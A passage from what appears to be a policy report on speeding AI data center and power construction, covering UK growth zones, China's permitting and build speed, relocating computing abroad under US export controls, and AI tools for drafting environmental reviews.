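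The British evaluation didn't count a job as additional if it had only moved into the zone from nearby. But relocation can be a real gain if the goal is to build AI infrastructure sooner. If a company would have waited seven years for power near London and gets it in three years in Scotland, moving saves four years. Whether that speeds up construction overall depends on whether the new site has spare power or the company has taken another project's place in the queue.

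### Subsidies and accountability

The AI Now Institute argues in *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* that companies in these zones get lucrative tax breaks in exchange for investment, that nothing holds them accountable to the community, and that residents rarely benefit.

OpenAI's response is to share the gains, and its 2024 proposal suggested that states could require companies to give part of the new computing power to public universities. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting* reports that the proposal would also set some aside locally. OpenAI (2025) later argued that communities should have a stake in the projects' success. But states would have to insist on these terms while competing with one another for the same data centers. Computing time at a state university also doesn't help people living next to the generators.

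The British government will let English councils keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, from the zones for 25 years. It estimates that this will be worth £5 million to £10 million a year for each site, while a 500-megawatt data center could save up to £80 million a year through discounted electricity. The government says other customers won't pay for the discount, because data centers near Scottish wind farms use power that the grid often can't carry south. If that is right, most of the money is a reward for choosing a useful location, but it goes to the company rather than the council.

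None of this gives residents a say. *Zoned Out*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, found that 84 percent of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centers were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to put zones in those groups' areas. The report also found no national consultation on the zones. A few months of consultation in 2025 could have provided accountability with little delay to sites that still lack power.

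Promises of jobs deserve particular caution. The British government took its estimate of 5,000 jobs for the North East zone from the developer, according to EuropeanPowell. A minister later put direct jobs at 1,600, of which 1,200 were in construction, leaving 400 permanent jobs across ten data centers.

### What a zone can't supply

About 73 gigawatts of data centers were waiting for a grid connection in Great Britain in mid-2025, and only about 2 gigawatts had one, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter that draws on the energy regulator's figures. Five zones at the minimum size would need 2.5 gigawatts, more than all the data centers connected so far. Giving the zones priority helps the country as a whole only if the projects they overtake were speculative, as many probably were. Otherwise, it shifts the wait to other projects.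 Even favored projects can be delayed. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) describes one that can't get enough power.

Priority orders for equipment also redirect supply without increasing it. Fist notes that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A federal order could send the next turbine to an AI zone, but the town or factory that had ordered it would wait longer. A government in an AI race might accept that delay in exchange for more computing.

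Large zones also need many workers in one place. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a figure of about 8,000 construction jobs for Paducah. At the same number of jobs per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt zone would need around 22,000 workers, and Fist's plan has no measures to train or house them. Several zones under construction at once would compete for the same electricians.

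The need for local consent is hard to confine to a zone, because exhaust, traffic and noise cross its boundary, as do the power lines and gas pipelines that a large site needs. Both counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoria on data centers. These didn't bind the city, which has its own zoning, and the only reason the Energy Department gave for turning the proposals down was that it was concentrating its resources elsewhere. But a developer at Oak Ridge who wanted to build a substation or a second campus outside the city would have needed approval from one of those counties.

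## Why China builds faster

China builds quickly even outside its special economic zones. In 2025 it added 543 gigawatts of power capacity, around twice as much as Germany has in total, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). American developers added 53 gigawatts, the most in a year since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The American figure includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

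Capacity overstates what China gained, because wind and solar farms produce little or nothing much of the time. At the end of 2025 they made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity but supplied only 22 percent of its electricity, according to China's State Council (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar produced roughly a third as much as a gigawatt of other capacity. Most new American capacity is also wind or solar, so China's gain is still about ten times as large as America's.

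China added generating capacity more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Its total rose from 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), to 4,160 at the end of October 2026, according to National Energy Administration figures in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is an increase of about 270 gigawatts in ten months, compared with about 400 in the same months of 2025 by the same calculation. 2025 was unusual because developers hurried to connect solar farms before June, when new projects lost their guaranteed price. Even so, China added three times as much capacity in the first ten months of 2026 as American developers planned to add in the whole year.

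The gap is similar for nuclear reactors. Chinese builders usually finish one in five to six years, while French and American builders need roughly twice as long, according to Liu, He and colleagues' *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025). The International Energy Agency (IEA) finds that China has half of the 78 gigawatts of reactors under construction worldwide. China's cabinet, the State Council, approved about ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse*, and another eight on July 31, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026).

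*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took 675 days from the start of construction to first production in China and 918 in the United States. China started 95 factories in that decade and the United States started 22. The gap in construction time opened mostly because American builders slowed down. In the 1990s, they took 665 days. NEPA and the Clean Air Act were already in force then, so those laws can't be the whole explanation.

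The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, more recently estimated 12 to 16 months in China and Taiwan and about 24 in the United States and Europe. It finds that permits add only a few months, because companies can get many of them while they build. It attributes the longer construction to shorter working hours and to stricter rules that lead to more complicated designs, and faster permitting would do little to change either.

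The United States leads China in data center capacity, and DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) projects that it will keep a substantial lead through 2030.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW, including 15 GW of batteries |
| Power capacity in 2026 | About 270 GW added by the end of October | 86 GW planned for the year, including 24 GW of batteries |
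| Time to build a reactor | 5 to 6 years | More than 11 years at Vogtle |
| Time to build a chip factory, 2010–2020 | 675 days | 918 days |
| Data centers' electricity use in 2030, projected | 774 TWh | 521 to 843 TWh |

The Chinese projection in the last row is from an industry report covered in China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). The two countries may count data centers differently.

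### Land and permission

The Chinese state owns all urban land, and village collectives own most rural land. Villagers generally can't sell a field to a developer. Instead, a local government takes the land, pays compensation, reclassifies the land and sells the right to use it, for up to 50 years for industrial use. Because the local government also writes the land-use plan, a site usually comes with its zoning settled, whereas an American developer has to find a willing seller and then ask a council for a rezoning.

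Development and reform commissions, the planning bodies at every level of government, then handle the project itself. Reactors need the State Council's approval. Some other types of project, including many power plants, need a commission's approval, while most privately financed projects only have to register. Builders can do a lot of work before the formal decision. Within days of the July reactor approvals, the state company CNNC said preparatory work was under way at its sites. In China as elsewhere, construction times exclude this early work and the years of site studies before it.

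### Officials who want the project

The Communist Party decides whether Chinese mayors are promoted, and they don't risk being voted out as Warrenton's council members were. Economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to rise if their provinces' economies grew faster. Later research by Victor Shih and colleagues found that personal connections mattered more for the most senior posts. Local governments also have a financial motive, because they earn money from land sales and taxes.

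Coal plant approvals give better evidence of the effect of local incentives. In late 2014 the central government handed these decisions to the provinces. Mengjia Ren and colleagues found that the approval rate was about three times as high under provincial control, and that the increase was larger in provinces with large coal industries. The builders and the pollution laws had hardly changed, so the transfer probably caused most of the increase.

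A Chinese local government may be both the applicant for a data center and the authority that decides the application. Local governments, state telecom companies and a few favoured technology firms own or run most Chinese data centers, according to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, a law article comparing AI regulation in the two countries.

### Banks, power lines and practised builders

According to Wu, Chinese banks prefer to lend to local governments and state companies, which seem less likely to default than small private firms. Liu and colleagues write that nuclear companies get low-interest loans and stable electricity prices from the state. Such loans let a builder start work without first persuading private investors that the project will be profitable.

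Two state companies run nearly all of China's transmission network, and they plan, pay for and build the lines themselves. State Grid, the larger one, started work on a line of about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang to the eastern province of Anhui in January 2016 and had it running by September 2019. SunZia, a quarter as long, took 17 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. The comparison overstates China's advantage a little because it leaves out the planning before 2016.

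Steady orders keep crews and suppliers in practice. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow in 2026 by 5.5 percent in China and close to 2 percent in the United States. Chinese companies build reactors in batches of six to ten, The Tribune reports, citing an EIA analysis. Liu and colleagues report that China imported reactors in the 1990s while its own firms learned to make simple parts. The firms moved on to reactor cores after 2005, and China built about 30 reactors of two domestic models. Some Chinese parts now cost half as much as imported ones. China's construction costs per unit of capacity halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly flat, while American costs had risen about tenfold since the 1960s.

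The American AP1000 reactor shows how much practice matters. China's first, at Sanmen, took about nine years to build, from 2009 to 2018. Vogtle, which uses the same design, took more than eleven. Even with Chinese rules, land and finance, the unfamiliar reactor took at least three years longer than familiar ones. Chinese engineers have since developed a larger version of the design, and two of the reactors approved in July are the first that a company will build as a standard batch.

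### Objectors and the courts

Chinese citizens have been able to sue officials under a national law since 1990, but judges depend on local Party leaders for their careers, and courts rarely stop a project those leaders want. Registered environmental groups have been able to sue on the public's behalf since 2015, but they mostly do so over pollution that has already happened.

Lawsuits occasionally stop projects in China. In 2020 a Kunming court ordered a halt to a hydroelectric dam in Yunnan that would have flooded habitat of the endangered green peacock. The environmental group Friends of Nature had sued three years earlier, and the court based its ruling on the risk of future harm. Such suits are familiar in the United States, but this one was a landmark in China because so few succeed there.

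China's land ownership, planning approval, promotion system and weak courts are matters of law and politics that another government could in theory copy, although the United States would have to amend its Constitution to copy most of them. Experienced builders and suppliers are a matter of industrial capacity, which in nuclear power took China about two decades of orders to develop. State banks and grid companies depend on both, since a law can create a state bank but not the savings it lends. A country that copied only the rules would get permission sooner but then wait for crews, turbines and transformers, as American developers already do.

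### The rules China enforces

China has had an environmental impact assessment law since 2003. It sorts projects into three levels, much as NEPA does, from a full report down to a simple registration form. The authorities must decide on a full report within 60 days of accepting it. They can reject a project because of the harm it would do, which NEPA alone doesn't let an American agency do. For years many companies built first and did the paperwork afterwards because the fines were trivial. A 2016 amendment raised the fine for starting without approval to between 1 and 5 percent of the total investment, which could be as much as $500 million for a $10 billion campus.

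China also sets efficiency standards for data centers, measured by dividing a site's total electricity use by what its servers use. A perfectly efficient site would score 1. A 2024 national plan capped this ratio at 1.25 for new large data centers and 1.2 in the hubs where the government wants them built. A site that needs 125 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of servers, like the dry-cooled example in the discussion of water, would exceed the hub limit. The city of Beijing has been stricter, banning new data centers from its central districts in 2018 and allowing only efficient ones elsewhere.

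The central government also stops projects that provinces have approved. In 2017 it suspended more than 100 coal power projects totaling about 120 gigawatts, many of them approved in the rush that followed the 2014 change. After the Fukushima accident in 2011 it froze new reactor approvals for more than a year, and it still has not allowed any nuclear power plants to be built inland. A national minimum of about 120 million hectares of farmland also limits, in principle, how much land local governments can convert for construction.

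Protesters have stopped projects as well. In June 2007 thousands of people in Xiamen marched against a plant that would make paraxylene, a chemical used in polyester. The company moved it to a less populated peninsula down the coast, where it exploded in 2015. Ningbo dropped a paraxylene project after protests in 2012. In 2013 officials in Jiangmen cancelled a uranium-processing complex a day after residents marched against it. The protesters had no legal right to a hearing that could have stopped these projects, but they succeeded because local leaders feared unrest. Developers therefore can't tell in advance which projects protests will stop.

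Each province also sets its own requirements for where companies store data and how they secure it, and Wu argues that this makes local protectionism easier. Local experiments can become national policy. Foreign investors could own at most half of a data center until April 2024, when the central government relaxed the limit in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. By then, Shanghai's Lin-Gang zone and others had worked with foreign partners for years.

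### What the speed costs

The Three Gorges Dam displaced about 1.3 million people. Smaller land seizures have affected far more villages. In a 2011 survey of 17 provinces by Landesa, a land-rights organisation, 43 percent of villages had lost land to the government since the late 1990s. Farmers received an average of about $17,850 an acre, while local governments resold land, mostly for commercial and residential building, for an average of $740,000 an acre. A 2019 revision of the land law removed the ceiling on compensation, required 30 days' public notice and listed the purposes for which officials may take land. The list includes a broad category, large-scale development under an approved plan.

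Some of the new power plants are dirty. Capacity at thermal plants, most of which burn coal, grew 6 percent in 2025 to just over 1,500 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief. Plants of all kinds ran an average of 214 fewer hours in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Yicai. The drop is partly due to more solar, which always runs for fewer hours, but it also suggests that China has been adding capacity faster than it needs.

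Data centers are the clearest example of waste. Wu writes that many local governments built them for political reasons that conflicted with demand, which left a surplus of computing capacity. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that officials and companies had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. Many of the data centers were in western provinces with cheap power, far from the coastal cities where most users live. Distance hardly matters for training a model, but it slows services that must respond immediately. American counties sometimes prevent this kind of mistake by refusing speculative data centers, though they usually refuse them for other reasons.

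### Speed without enough chips

China's spare power should help it in AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes an "electron gap" that the country's power buildout could help bridge. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) reports that China is using wind, solar and batteries to expand data centers and offer them cheaper power.

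But American export controls keep the best AI chips out of China, apart from those that companies smuggle in or rent abroad. China made less than 20 percent of the chips it used in 2023, and according to Wu its most advanced domestic chips are poor in quality and expensive. A country that could power 60 gigawatts of new data centers a year but had chips for only five would still be limited to five if it built twice as fast. Faster approval of power lines would let an American company waiting years for a substation open its data center sooner, but it wouldn't help a Chinese company that is waiting for processors.

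Abundant power can make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a large Huawei system used about 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of computing as Nvidia's equivalent. Matching a 100-megawatt American site would therefore take about 230 megawatts, which China could supply much more easily than the United States could. Huawei would still have to get enough chips made. China can put up the factory buildings quickly, but it can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits and are made only by ASML of the Netherlands.

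If China overcame its chip shortage, its advantage in construction could matter quickly, because the power plants and builders would already be there. It would matter even more in an industrial explosion, where most of the work would go into the kinds of factories, mines and machinery plants that Chinese firms regularly build. How much a chip shortage would limit that advantage depends on how much computing it takes to direct a factory full of robots, which nobody knows yet.

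China's own rules would start to limit growth at the highest speeds. Under the equation for a fixed wait, an economy that could otherwise double every month would double every two months if each new project first needed a 60-day environmental review.

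## Moving computing to countries that approve it sooner

A company that can't get approval to build in one country can try another without waiting for any government to change its laws. Choosing a country for its lighter rules or faster approval is called regulatory arbitrage. The argument that one permissive country is enough to keep an AI buildout going relies on it. How well it works depends on how many countries would accept the projects and who controls the chips that have to go there.

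### What can move easily

Training a model needs no users nearby. A developer sends the training data to wherever the chips are and copies the finished model back. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A 10-gigabit commercial line would carry it in

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes.

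Data centres can also serve distant users for most purposes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 0.11 seconds to go from Washington to Abu Dhabi and back. Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice that delay, but it would matter more for a robot that needs constant instructions.

Electricity is much harder to find abroad than bandwidth. A host government can waive a hearing, but data centers still need generating capacity, and gas turbines come from the same few makers wherever they are built. Running a 5-gigawatt campus around the clock would take slightly more electricity than the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gets from its four reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of the country's power.

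Companies also worry that someone could steal a trained model by copying its parameters, so they have to trust the host country's courts, police and intelligence agencies. Some services are harder to move abroad because European rules restrict sending personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection, and many governments and banks want their data processed at home. Training is less affected, since developers can leave such data out.

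### How eight countries approve data centers

Most of the times in this table are legal limits or targets. They are usually counted only from when an application is complete, so real projects take longer.

| Country | Main rule for a new data center | Pause and present status | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Must match its demand with generation or storage on site or nearby, and get 80% of its yearly electricity from new Irish renewables | Grid operator turned away most new connections around Dublin from 2021; the conditions at left replaced this in December 2025 | 8 weeks at the council, with a target of 18 more on appeal |
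| Netherlands | Sites over 10 hectares that need 70 MW or more may go only in two northern areas | A national halt in 2022 became this permanent limit; Amsterdam accepts no new sites until at least 2030 | 8 weeks, or 26 for complex permits |
| Singapore | Companies compete for capacity that the government releases in batches | Paused 2019–2022, capped since | About 8 months in the latest round |
| Germany | New sites must meet an efficiency ratio of 1.2 and reuse some waste heat, under a 2023 law | No national pause; Frankfurt confines data centers to certain districts | 3 to 7 months for the emissions permit that large backup generators need |
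| United Kingdom | Council permission, or a national process for the largest projects | None | 13 weeks, or 16 with an environmental assessment; about 18 months nationally |
| Japan | A technical check against the building code, if the zoning allows the use | No national pause | 35 days, extendable to 70 |
| Malaysia | A federal task force vets projects; states control land and water | No national pause; Johor banned the two most water-intensive classes in late 2025 | No published limit; a fast lane offers a power connection in 12 months |
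| UAE | State-linked companies supply the land and power | None | No published limit |

Getting permission takes less than a year in most of these countries, and the long waits are for grid connections. In Japan, a builder can get a building code check in weeks and then wait up to ten years for power near Tokyo. In Ireland, where data centers used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, planning permission around Dublin was little use if the grid operator wouldn't connect the building.

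The restrictive countries also differ in how they limit construction. Singapore sets a cap, and the Dutch rule effectively bars large sites across most of the country. Ireland used to have something close to a veto, but a company may now apply if it can pay for its own power plant and enough new wind and solar farms. A rich AI developer that wants to build quickly would probably prefer the Irish rule.

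### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, after a decade of construction had strained its land, water and electricity supply. The Malaysian state of Johor is across a narrow strait, close enough to serve Singapore's users with no noticeable delay. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that the pause sent $35 billion of investment to Johor. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba all invested there. The property consultancy JLL expects the state's capacity to grow eightfold to 7,000 megawatts, which implies about 875 megawatts today.

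Singapore ended the pause in 2022 but did not return to open approval. It invited applications in December 2025, received more than 20 proposals, and on August 21, 2026 gave four operators 50 megawatts each, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026). The government will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round. At the growth rate S&P Global forecast for 2026, American data centers add 200 megawatts about every four days.

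Malaysia made it easier for data centre companies to build there. In 2023 the national utility opened a fast track for power connections, shortening a wait that had often lasted three years or more. A federal Data Centre Task Force has approved 27 projects since February 2025, worth an estimated 226 billion ringgit (about $55 billion), according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). For a company facing a five-year wait for a substation at home, a 12-month connection would matter far more than a quicker zoning vote.

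Approvals have far outpaced the power supply. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). That exceeds Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024, which was just over 20,000 megawatts. Some of these projects may never need all the power allotted to them. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed for large amounts of electricity ahead of future AI demand to lock in the price, and would pay a penalty if they didn't use it.

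### Large campuses in the Gulf

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. Humain, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund's AI company, plans about 6 gigawatts of capacity by 2034.

Neither project needs a vote from a county board, and the governments control the land and the power companies. Both projects did have to wait for US permission to buy chips. In November 2025, six months after the campus announcement, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each. That many chips would use roughly 100 megawatts, or 2 percent of the planned campus's power capacity.

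The Gulf has also become more dangerous. In March 2026, drone strikes during the war with Iran damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. A company that moves a campus there trades a risk of delay for a risk of losing the building, and insurers and lenders will charge for that risk.

### TSMC in Kumamoto and Arizona

Chip factories are much harder to relocate than computing, because they depend on specialised suppliers and thousands of trained workers. TSMC's factories in Japan and the United States allow a rough comparison of how quickly one company can build in each country.

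TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, took 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in December 2024. Its first Arizona factory took about 43 months, from April 2021 to late 2024. In January 2025 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, complained that permits in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and that the company had spent $35 million helping to draw up 18,000 rules because existing codes didn't cover its plant.

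Permits probably explain only part of the 11-month gap between TSMC's Arizona and Kumamoto factories. Both buildings were ready for their first machines after roughly 18 to 20 months, so most of Arizona's delay came later, while crews installed equipment. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers. The Arizona factory also makes far more advanced chips, which need more machines and steps, while Kumamoto makes older types for cars and cameras.

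TSMC stayed in Arizona despite slow approvals. It raised its planned American investment from $12 billion in 2020 to $165 billion by March 2025, because its largest customers are American and the US government was offering subsidies and threatening tariffs. Kumamoto's attractions included Sony as a customer and partner, and a Japanese subsidy worth roughly two-fifths of the cost. In both places, money and customers seem to have mattered more than the speed of permits.

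### Export controls decide who may host

An AI data center abroad usually needs American chips, and American export law applies to those chips wherever they go. Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced ones since 2022, and got around that restriction by renting them in Southeast Asia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one firm ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for Alibaba.

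A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center supplying significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said the rule aims to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

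The threshold is low. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the licence applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, manages about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

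12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The number of H100s at the licence threshold would draw about 1 megawatt, including cooling. A 100-megawatt data center full of H100s would therefore need a licence if it rented more than about 1 percent of its capacity to Chinese customers. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because the rule counts data centers together if they run as one network. Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

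The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts users headquartered in the United States. Microsoft can therefore send these chips to a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian company there needs US approval for the same chips.

The rule had effects almost at once. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It wasn't clear whether the halt was temporary. On November 24 the United States blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six related firms, and Malaysia told its data centers not to host them. Mustaffa's source expected that up to half of the capacity already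 contracted in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's estimate, but lenders had also become warier of projects that depended on Chinese customers.

Malaysia had little room to resist American conditions on chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that the country would accept a US requirement that chips American companies make there be exported only to the United States. He refused to accept similar limits on Chinese and other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But a Chinese investor who is free to build a data center in Johor still needs US approval to equip it with Nvidia chips.

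Export controls therefore barely limit an American company that wants to escape slow approvals at home, but they do much more to limit a third country that wants to host projects other countries refuse. The calculation in which a small region overtakes the rest of the world in about six years assumed that the region could get everything it needed from the start, but getting chips now requires the US government's consent. This would change if China, or anyone else, could export comparable chips in large numbers.

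### Opposition in the host countries

Residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first protests against a data center in February 2026. AsiaOne compares emerging Asia to Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore several years ago, when fast growth began to raise concerns about water and electricity. In Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, the opposition Socialist Party attacked a large project for putting corporations ahead of communities. The state government wants developers to buy 30 percent of some kinds of work and equipment locally.

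Johor has mostly responded by setting conditions, such as requiring new projects to show where their electricity will come from. The state's 19 operating data centers asked for about 73 million litres of treated water a day and got approval for 21 million, just over 1 percent of what the state produces (EconoTimes, *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output*, 2026). Officials blamed drought for low reservoirs, but Malaysia's investment minister warned in October that states sometimes approve data centers without considering the water supply (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026).

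Electricity may cause a larger dispute. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centers could account for about 40 percent of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). The federal government is trying to prevent a conflict by planning data centers' power needs separately from those of other industries.

Local concerns can slow a chip factory even where residents mostly welcome it, as in Kumamoto, Japan. The area's drinking water comes from underground, so TSMC's Japanese subsidiary promised to replace the groundwater it pumps, partly by paying farmers to flood their fields. In June 2025, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said work on a second factory was late because the first had made local traffic so bad.

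Johor's restrictions came when it had less than a gigawatt running. If opposition responds to the size of the buildings and the strain on pipes and power lines, a much faster buildout would provoke it sooner, so the time it took in Johor would be a poor guide to how long another host would stay welcoming. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that inquiries about Thailand were already increasing.

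Projects in the Gulf monarchies are less likely to face protests, but very few people decide whether they go ahead. If the Emirati government changed its mind, or the US government withdrew its chip licences, 5 gigawatts would stop at once. A company that moves abroad to avoid many local vetoes may end up depending on those two governments.

### How much of a blocked project reappears elsewhere

Johor, Malaysia, is the best evidence that computing blocked in one country gets built in another. Singapore had approved 768 megawatts of data centers on state industrial land over about five years. At that pace, its three-year pause would have blocked about 460 megawatts. Johor had almost no data centers in 2021 and now has nearly twice that amount.

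The $35 billion figure measures all of Johor's growth, and Singapore's pause and the cap that followed caused only some unknown part of it. Most of that growth came after Singapore had started approving data centers again, when the AI boom raised demand everywhere. American export controls sent Chinese customers to the region in the same years. Land in Johor was also much cheaper, so some companies would have gone there anyway.

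A Dutch case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a refusal moves a project or only removes one option, because large companies look at several countries at once. Meta stopped work on a large data center in Zeewolde in March 2022, after national politicians turned against it. Earlier that month, it had announced another in Talavera de la Reina, Spain. Meta had plainly planned both, so counting the Spanish site as the Dutch project relocated would be a mistake.

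Economists have studied for decades whether regulation drives industry abroad, usually by looking at factories and strict environmental rules. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that the effect exists but is small compared with the effects of transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers. Data centers should be more mobile than those factories because they deliver their output over networks, but they can only go where they can get electricity and chips.

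Refusals in the United States have led to few visible moves abroad, because developers still have many other sites available at home. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, which covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

Other countries couldn't yet host much more computing. Johor's planned 7 gigawatts, the UAE's 5 and Humain's 6 add up to 18 gigawatts, about what S&P Global expected American data centers to add in 2026. If the United States stopped building, this capacity could replace about one year of its growth, but would take several years to build. If annual additions doubled every year, the 18 gigawatts would cover less than seven months of the second year's additions.

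For now, a single project that is refused will probably be built elsewhere, usually in the same country and sometimes a year or two late. If a small country pauses approvals, investment can move to a neighbour that has land, power and access to chips. If the United States as a whole refused projects, they would be harder to move abroad, because the places that might take them are too small and depend on American chips.

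## Using AI to speed up permits, and to fight them

Most companies that want to build quickly still need domestic approval. AI could shorten the wait by doing some of the paperwork, but opponents can use the same models to write objections and find mistakes in applications. How much either side gains depends on how much of the wait is due to work rather than delays that would remain even if the work took no time.

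### Where the time goes

A full NEPA review includes most of the steps in any large permitting process, and AI can take over some of them much more easily than others.

| Step | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Find and summarise existing studies | Field surveys, some lasting a full year |
| Drafting | Most of the writing | Experts' checks |
| Checking completeness | Nearly all of it | Doing a study that turns out to be missing |
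| Consulting tribes and wildlife agencies | Prepare the files | Waiting for their replies |
| Answering comments | Sort letters, draft replies | The comment period, and any new analysis |
| Deciding | Summarise the record | Officials' judgement, hearings, votes |
| Defending the decision in court | Search the record, draft briefs | The court's calendar |

However good the software is, a biologist has to wait for the nesting season to find out whether eagles nest near a site. Official review times exclude part of this wait. In Nevada, the Bureau of Land Management had the mining company Orla update almost 20 reports before the agency issued the notice that starts the official review period, according to E&E News' *'Test case' for NEPA*.

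Consultation also depends on how quickly other agencies and tribes respond. Federal wildlife agencies normally have 135 days for a formal consultation under the Endangered Species Act, and tribes usually have 30 days to respond to a finding about historic places. AI could help an agency send out its files sooner, but if every agency did so, a tribal office with two or three staff would receive many more files at once, and its review might become the slowest step.

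Checking that an application is complete is the easiest step to automate. The Clean Air Act's one-year limit on major-source permit decisions starts only when the application is complete, so a model that finds a missing table before the company files could save weeks of correspondence with the permitting agency.

### PermitAI and its results

In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to modernise their permitting technology, and the White House's environmental council followed with an action plan. The main AI project is PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory began for the Energy Department in 2023. The department has four partner agencies in the project and aimed to finish developing the tools in 2026.

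*PermitAI*, a slide presentation from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports early results. More than 700 testers used a search tool and chatbot covering over 140,000 NEPA documents, and the laboratory estimates that research efficiency rose by around 50 percent. Another tool, CommentNEPA, cut the time needed to sort public comments by 94 percent on average. For drafting, 19 experts estimated that AI could save one to five hours on each subsection, or up to roughly 15 percent. The presentation doesn't give the method behind the 50 and 94 percent figures, and the laboratory is looking for commercial partners.

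The drafting estimate comes from work on *DraftNEPABench*, a benchmark by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues with 102 tasks based on published impact statements. In each task, a coding agent (an AI system that can open files and use software tools) had to write one section from about six source documents. Experts wrote the scoring guides, and three AI models graded the drafts from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Code scored highest at 3.75, but accuracy was its weakest area at 3.47. Human experts gave it 4.10 on a sample of 25 tasks, though they saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated highest for each task.

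Those agents used 2025 models, and today's are much stronger, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the timings are more useful. On average, the agents finished a section in about 8 to 14 minutes. If the estimated savings of five hours and 15 percent describe the same subsection, a person needs about 33 hours to write it without AI, and the experts expected to spend about 28 hours on it with AI, presumably reading the sources and checking the facts.

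### Sorting comments and digitising records

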